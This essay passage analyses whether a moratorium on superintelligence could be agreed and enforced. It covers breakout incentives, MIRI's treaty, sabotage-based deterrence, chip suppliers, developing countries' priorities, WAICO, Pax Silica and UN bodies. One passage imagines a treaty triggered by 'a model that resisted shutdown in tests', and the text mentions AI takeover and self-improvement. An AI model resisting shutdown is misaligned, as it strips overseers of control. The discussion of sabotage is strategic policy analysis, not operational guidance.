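Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, doubts that a moratorium could last even if governments signed one. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argues that governments that took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it would also see that a lead of months could decide who dominates the world. Each would be tempted to attempt a breakout, leaving or breaking the agreement to reach the forbidden capability before others could respond. Each would fear that its rival was about to do the same. The final advance to that capability could be very quick if AI systems took over AI research and began to improve themselves.

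Cheating was less dangerous under nuclear arms control than it would be under a moratorium on superintelligence. If the Soviet Union had secretly built a few hundred extra warheads, the United States would still have had thousands with which to retaliate. A state without superintelligence, however, might have no effective way to respond to a rival that had it.

The usual reply is that a breakout requires chips and data centres, which are slow to build and hard to hide. MIRI's researchers think that intelligence agencies could probably find a secret data centre with 10,000 advanced chips. They are unsure about one with 1,000 and think it could be quite difficult to find one with fewer than 100. Even the fastest builders need months to complete a large data centre, and a state that first had to create its own chip industry might need a decade or more.

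This is a good answer to the fear of a secret breakout, but a state could expel the inspectors and use the data centres it already had. Under MIRI's assumptions about chip speed, 100,000 H100 chips would pass the limit of 10²⁴ operations in less than three hours and could finish a training run 1,000 times the limit in about four months. Other governments would have roughly that long to stop the violator, though nobody knows whether such a run would produce superintelligence.

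MIRI's researchers accept that letting states keep their chips shortens the time needed for a breakout, but they think the continued use of today's AI justifies this. If governments wanted more protection, they could install switches that let each side disable the other's chips, or put important data centres in third countries. But a Chinese leader might fear that Washington would use such a switch during a crisis over Taiwan, and an American president would have the same fear about Beijing.

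Aschenbrenner's objection becomes stronger as AI systems get better at AI research, because the remaining distance to superintelligence shrinks. Governments that stopped early would have more time to respond to a breakout, but they would have to act on weaker evidence of danger.

### Threats in place of trust

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also doubt that a voluntary moratorium would hold. Armed forces want many of the abilities it would forbid, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. But Hendrycks and his coauthors also reject a race for dominance, because they expect rivals to sabotage any project that seems close to success. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

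A state would begin by spying on a threatening project. It could then corrupt the training data or make chips fail, and later openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre's power or cooling. As a last resort, it could fire missiles at the building. If each state expects its rivals to do this, it has little reason to start a project that they will wreck. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that the major powers are already close to this situation and don't need a treaty to create it.

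The threat of sabotage requires less shared belief than a moratorium does. A state has as much reason to sabotage a superintelligence that it expects its rival to control as one that it expects its rival to lose control of. Threats of sabotage could therefore work between governments that disagree about the risk of losing control, provided that each fears the other's success.

Deterrence through threats of sabotage would still leave rivals with much to negotiate. Hendrycks and colleagues want them to make clear which actions would provoke which response, avoid fortifying data centres, and distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. They suggest that states use the threat of attack to demand inspections. The rivals would then have to agree on what counts as a dangerous project, much as they would under a treaty. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that the arrangement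 is stable only if each side can see the other's projects well enough and can sabotage them. A state that became much better at hiding or defending its projects could resume the race.

The main objection is that sabotage could start a war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only missiles could still threaten them, and using missiles could lead to nuclear war. Hendrycks and colleagues think missile strikes would probably be unnecessary because states have so many quieter options. But a hidden attack has no deterrent effect if the victim mistakes it for a technical fault, and a state might blame its rival for an ordinary fault and retaliate.

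The payoffs from the LessWrong example suggest how large a risk of war a frightened government might accept. At a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, a state that has paused expects to lose 26 if its rival builds superintelligence. If a missile strike would certainly stop the rival but might start a war as bad as the catastrophe, which costs 90, the state expects to lose less by attacking when the chance of such a war is below 29 percent. A threat to attack would be believable, but it could easily end in disaster.

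The precedents are mostly attacks on weaker countries. American and Israeli cyberattacks damaged Iran's nuclear programme, and both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, before China had a bomb, but did not act. None of these cases shows how a nuclear-armed state would react to the destruction of its most valuable data centres.

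MIRI's treaty relies on the threat of force as well, so a moratorium would not remove the danger of war. But it would give states a chance to explain themselves and admit inspectors before anyone attacked. The promise not to retaliate would be less reassuring, because a government might well break it after missiles hit its territory.

### What lesser agreements would need

A moratorium demands more than the agreements below it on the ladder in three respects.

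| Agreement | Shared belief | Inspection | Terms to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on particular uses | That the use is dangerous to both | Often little, because forbidden software is hard to find | What counts as the forbidden use |
| Verified limits on training | That systems above some level are not worth the risk for now | Checks on large data centres and the supply of chips | The ceiling, and when to change it |
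| Moratorium | That nobody can yet develop more capable systems safely, and that stopping is worth the lost benefits | Checks on all but the smallest chip clusters, chip factories and some research | The freeze point, the limits on research, the response to violators and the exit |

A ban on particular uses of AI doesn't reduce the American lead, so the two governments don't have to negotiate what each will give up. Even a leader who doesn't believe AI could cause human extinction can agree that no machine should decide to launch nuclear weapons. Negotiators still have to define the forbidden use, and they have yet to settle, for example, what counts as a "major" military action. A state could also build superintelligence without breaking any such ban.

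Verified limits also raise the question of where to freeze, but less sharply. If negotiators set the ceiling above the largest training run so far, neither country has to stop at once. The United States would probably reach the ceiling first, and China would then narrow the gap while American training runs could not grow further. The United States might accept this if it valued the extra months of progress, or if it expected better algorithms to keep it ahead.

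Those algorithms would also weaken the limit, so the parties would have to lower it regularly, and each change could reopen the dispute over who benefits. The parties could avoid some of these disputes by agreeing on a schedule at the start, though nobody can predict the pace of research that far ahead.

The two governments could also negotiate a moratorium in advance, to take effect only after a specified warning, such as a model that resisted shutdown in tests both countries could repeat. Neither would know exactly how far ahead or behind it would be at that moment, so each would have less reason to fight over the point at which development would stop. But Chinese negotiators might expect to be behind whenever the warning came.

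## Do other states share the interest, and are they needed?

Even if the United States and China agreed to a moratorium, other countries could undermine it. They could train the forbidden systems themselves, sell chipmaking machines to a state that had refused to sign, or let a foreign company build a data centre hidden from inspectors. If AI killed everyone, these countries would lose as much as the two rivals. They differ more in what they would lose from a smaller disaster or from the moratorium.

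| Group | Loss from a catastrophe short of extinction | Loss from a moratorium | How it could undermine one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip suppliers: the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan | Customers and, for the three in Asia, perhaps a war nearby | Part of a very profitable export trade | Supply a state outside the agreement |
| States with some frontier ambition, such as France, Britain, India, Russia and the Gulf states | Much the same as the leaders | The hope of catching up | Build powerful AI while the leaders stand still |
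| States that mainly want access | Possibly the most, because their hospitals and computer networks are weak | The benefits of better AI | Host other people's data centres |

### The countries that make the chips

Only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the leading AI processors, including Nvidia's. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, supply most of the fast memory those processors need, and Japanese companies dominate the markets for several essential chemicals and tools.

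None of these supplier countries can equip a frontier data centre alone, so each is better placed to enforce a moratorium than to break one. For example, the Dutch government could stop a new chip industry from emerging in the Gulf by blocking exports of chipmaking machines. The suppliers have the least power over China, which already makes its own, less advanced AI chips, so inspectors would still have to visit Chinese factories.

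These governments have accepted lost sales before. The Netherlands has never let ASML sell its most advanced machines to China, and in 2023 both it and Japan restricted sales of some older types under American pressure. But those controls affected sales to one country, while a moratorium could shrink the whole market. More than half of TSMC's revenue comes from high-performance computing, a category that includes AI chips. People would still need chips to run existing AI systems, so the suppliers would lose only part of this business.

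Taiwan also worries that a moratorium could reduce the world's dependence on its chips, a dependence that many Taiwanese believe discourages a Chinese invasion. China doesn't recognise Taiwan's government, so the two could hardly sign a treaty as equals. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) stopped recognising Taiwan's government after Beijing took over China's seat at the United Nations, but since the 1970s it has kept inspecting the island's nuclear sites under an arrangement that involves the United States. Inspectors for an AI agreement might visit TSMC's factories on similar terms.

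### The countries that hope to catch up

France's best-known AI developer, Mistral, has far less money than its American rivals. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. The Gulf states can afford huge data centres but need American chips to fill them. India's government launched a national AI programme in 2024 with 10,372 crore rupees (about $1.2 billion), according to The Daily Jagran. By comparison, the four largest American AI companies plan to spend nearly $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to Michael Kratsios, the White House's science policy director (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

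If a moratorium bound only the United States and China, other countries could eventually overtake them. A universal moratorium would remove that chance, but it would also stop the leaders from pulling away. A government that expects to keep falling further behind might prefer a universal moratorium to a continued race.

The two leaders would struggle to impose a freeze by force because Britain, France, India and Russia have nuclear weapons. Withholding chips would be safer, though Russia already evades Western sanctions and could turn to China for supplies.

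A pause becomes harder with each extra country whose cooperation is essential. With the odds from the earlier stag hunt example, a state could be 59 percent confident that its main rival and the four chip suppliers would all join, which is above the 44 percent it needs. Adding France, Britain, India, Russia and the Gulf states (counted as one) lowers its confidence to 35 percent, which is too low. In practice the odds would be better, because many countries would be more likely to join once Washington and Beijing had.

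### Why access comes first

Most countries have no prospect of building frontier AI and are asking for a share of its benefits. The Group of 77 (2026), a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" in a joint statement with China at a UN meeting in July. The bloc asked for training, finance, computing capacity and technology. It also supported human oversight and safeguards, but wanted practical help to go with them.

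The UN received more than 1,500 written submissions before that meeting. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. "Safety" can mean protecting children from chatbots as well as preventing extinction, so the other groups weren't necessarily more worried about superintelligence than governments were.

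A government can take extinction seriously and still have good reason to put access to AI first. A health minister in Malawi can't change how OpenAI trains its models but can decide whether clinics use AI to read X-rays. The UN estimates that nearly five million children under five die each year, most of them in sub-Saharan Africa and southern Asia. A minister who might prevent some of those deaths has little reason to spend time on a danger that only foreigners can avert.

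Developing countries also fear dependence. WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026) reports a UN scientific panel's finding that many of them rely on AI they can't build, inspect or adapt. Third World Network cites a RAND analysis in which American language models received about 93 percent of visits to the major platforms' websites in August 2025, and Chinese ones about 6 percent. Those figures leave out models that people download and run themselves, which include many of the most popular Chinese ones.

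Much of what these governments want is compatible with a moratorium like MIRI's, which would still let clinics and schools use existing AI. But the Group of 77 also wants its members to be able to shape the technology, and under MIRI's draft, a Kenyan team training a Swahili model could need permission from both the United States and China.

### Rival offers

China has built its appeal around these wishes. In Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping spoke of preventing "new historical injustice in AI" and criticised countries that put their own security above that of others, according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026). He promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, AI centres with six regional organisations, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries, as WAM's *Chinese President calls for equitable global AI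 governance* (2026) reports. The training places come to fewer than eight per country each year if shared among the Group of 77. Developing countries may gain more from Xi's support for open-source AI. He later proposed an open-source community for the BRICS group of emerging economies.

Xi also announced the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July. By August it had 37 members, 16 of them in Asia and 13 in Africa, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). None of the members belongs to the European Union or the G7 group of rich democracies. China's legislature has since ratified the agreement, according to Foreign Ministry remarks reported in Mchunu's *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

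Chinese state media describe WAICO as aiming to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", but do not list limiting AI development among its aims. Its members seem to want access to AI above all. At its first summit, Iran asked for affordable computing power and models for all countries, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*.

The United States offers other countries AI technology but opposes global rules for it. "We totally reject global governance of AI," Kratsios told a summit in New Delhi in February. He argued that focusing on speculative risks shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He offered them American chips and models, financing from American agencies, and Peace Corps volunteers to help them use the technology.

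The United States also leads Pax Silica, an initiative to secure the supply of chips and other materials for AI. It had 24 members by July, including India, according to *Five ASEAN countries join China-led AI group* (Starr, 2026). *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ* (Zerkalo.az) reports that China later invited the European Commission to join WAICO, but the Commission had already signed up to Pax Silica on behalf of the EU.

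Poor countries may get better offers from two competing suppliers than from one. But the competition makes it harder to win support for a moratorium, because neither power wants to tell poor countries to wait. In the UN General Assembly, a small country's vote counts as much as a large one's, but American opposition to global rules weakens the Assembly as a forum for AI. A small country negotiating alone with Washington has much less influence over the terms.

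### The United Nations in late 2026

The UN now has two bodies devoted to AI, a scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue. The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, The Republic reports. The American delegate called both bodies a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. But the United States does sign some international statements on AI, and in February it joined China and many others in endorsing the Delhi Declaration, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*.

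The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July. Its co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said that science can't guarantee that more capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm, according to Capital FM's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Understanding and Regulation*. The panel has begun publishing shorter briefs and should complete its first full assessment in 2027.

Catastrophe received less attention at the first Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) identifies access to AI as the theme most likely to produce commitments, and finds very little in the participants' statements about a forum for keeping AI from threatening peace or security. The co-chairs' later list of four areas of growing agreement, reproduced in UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, doesn't mention loss of control. It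 covers AI's promise for development, the gaps between countries, human rights, and the need to cooperate.

The second Global Dialogue on AI will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, have to seek "common understandings" among governments on the priorities for governing AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

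The Dialogue is an unlikely place to negotiate a moratorium. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) points out that the process can't impose binding limits on the United States or China. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, called agreement among 193 members "almost impossible". The panel could be more useful because its experts come from every region, so governments would find it harder to dismiss their warnings as an American or Chinese trick.

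### The nuclear bargain

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 is a precedent for two rivals making a deal with the rest of the world. It let the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them. The other parties promised never to acquire any and to admit IAEA inspectors. In return, they would get help with civilian nuclear technology, and the five promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

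The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1967, while they backed opposite sides in the Vietnam War. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) argues that the superpowers colluded to keep the bomb from weaker states, much as two companies might agree to keep competitors out of a market.

Such cooperation helped prevent a South African nuclear test in 1977. The Soviet Union spotted an apparent test site in the Kalahari desert and told the United States. South Africa called off the test under pressure from the United States and other Western governments, though it went on to build six bombs in secret before giving them up. The United States also pressed its own allies, including South Korea and Taiwan, to abandon nuclear weapons programmes.

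Critics have always called the treaty unfair. India never signed it, and the Indian politician Jaswant Singh titled a 1998 article "Against Nuclear Apartheid". The five still have their weapons more than half a century later, so other countries can reasonably say that the promise of disarmament was empty. Even so, only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, while President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have them in the 1970s.

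### What a bargain on AI would contain

In a similar bargain on AI, the United States and China could offer other countries existing models, computing time and money to adapt AI to local languages. Those countries would promise not to train systems above an agreed ceiling and to let inspectors check their large data centres. Through Pax Silica and WAICO, the two powers have already gathered many of the countries they would need. Each could press its own partners, as Washington did with South Korea.

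This bargain would be fairer than the NPT in one respect, because the two leaders would have to obey the ceiling too. But they would still have the best existing models and most of the chips. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, insists in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance July 2026* (2026) that a handful of large economies can't decide AI governance alone. Other states would probably demand a say in how high the ceiling is and when it ends.

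Civilian help could also backfire. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Chips supplied for hospitals could similarly end up training a forbidden system. Access to computing power over the internet would be safer, because the supplier could cut off a customer who broke the rules. But poor countries may prefer models they can download, because no foreign government can switch those off.

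The United States and China currently compete to supply these countries, but they could still collude later. In the 1950s Washington and Moscow competed to export research reactors, but after India's 1974 nuclear test, they and other suppliers agreed on common rules for nuclear exports. Two leading AI states might similarly want to keep powerful systems from everyone else even if neither feared extinction, though they would need a stronger reason to stop their own development.

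### Does any state gain from superintelligence?

MIRI's researchers argue in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that no country has an incentive to build superintelligence once its leaders understand that it would kill them too. In their view, those leaders would want a treaty and would help enforce it.

The supplement's nuclear example is North Korea, which built nuclear weapons in defiance of international law but has never used them because nobody wins a nuclear war. That supports the claim that even reckless governments want to survive. But North Korea also left the NPT and built its weapons despite sanctions, which shows that a poor and isolated country can defy a nearly universal agreement when it sees an advantage.

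MIRI's researchers concede that a government might build superintelligence if it saw a 95 percent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of extinction. At those odds, the expected benefit of building exceeds the expected harm unless extinction is at least 19 times as bad as success is good. The researchers consider such odds far too optimistic, but a government would decide based on its own estimate.

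A poor state that doubts the danger of superintelligence may not want to build it but could still hope that someone else will, if it expects cheap medicine and faster growth as a result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a state would forgo benefits worth 5 under a moratorium and lose 100 in a catastrophe. If it puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent, the moratorium saves it an expected loss of 10 and is worth supporting. If it puts the risk at 1 percent, the moratorium saves it an expected loss of only 1, so it would want more than 4 in compensation.

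The same state might also agree to host a secret data centre. If a foreign company offered to pay it 3, and it saw a 1 percent risk of a catastrophe in which it would lose 100, its expected loss would be only 1 and it should accept. But if other countries had a 50 percent chance of finding the data centre and would respond with sanctions that cost it 10, its expected loss would rise to 6. It should then refuse, even though it still thought a catastrophe unlikely.

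This fits the second part of MIRI's argument, that a coalition of worried powers could change the incentives of a country that doesn't understand the threat. The coalition could pay a poor country to cooperate or punish it for refusing. It would have far less power over a sceptical United States, whose president has called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax.
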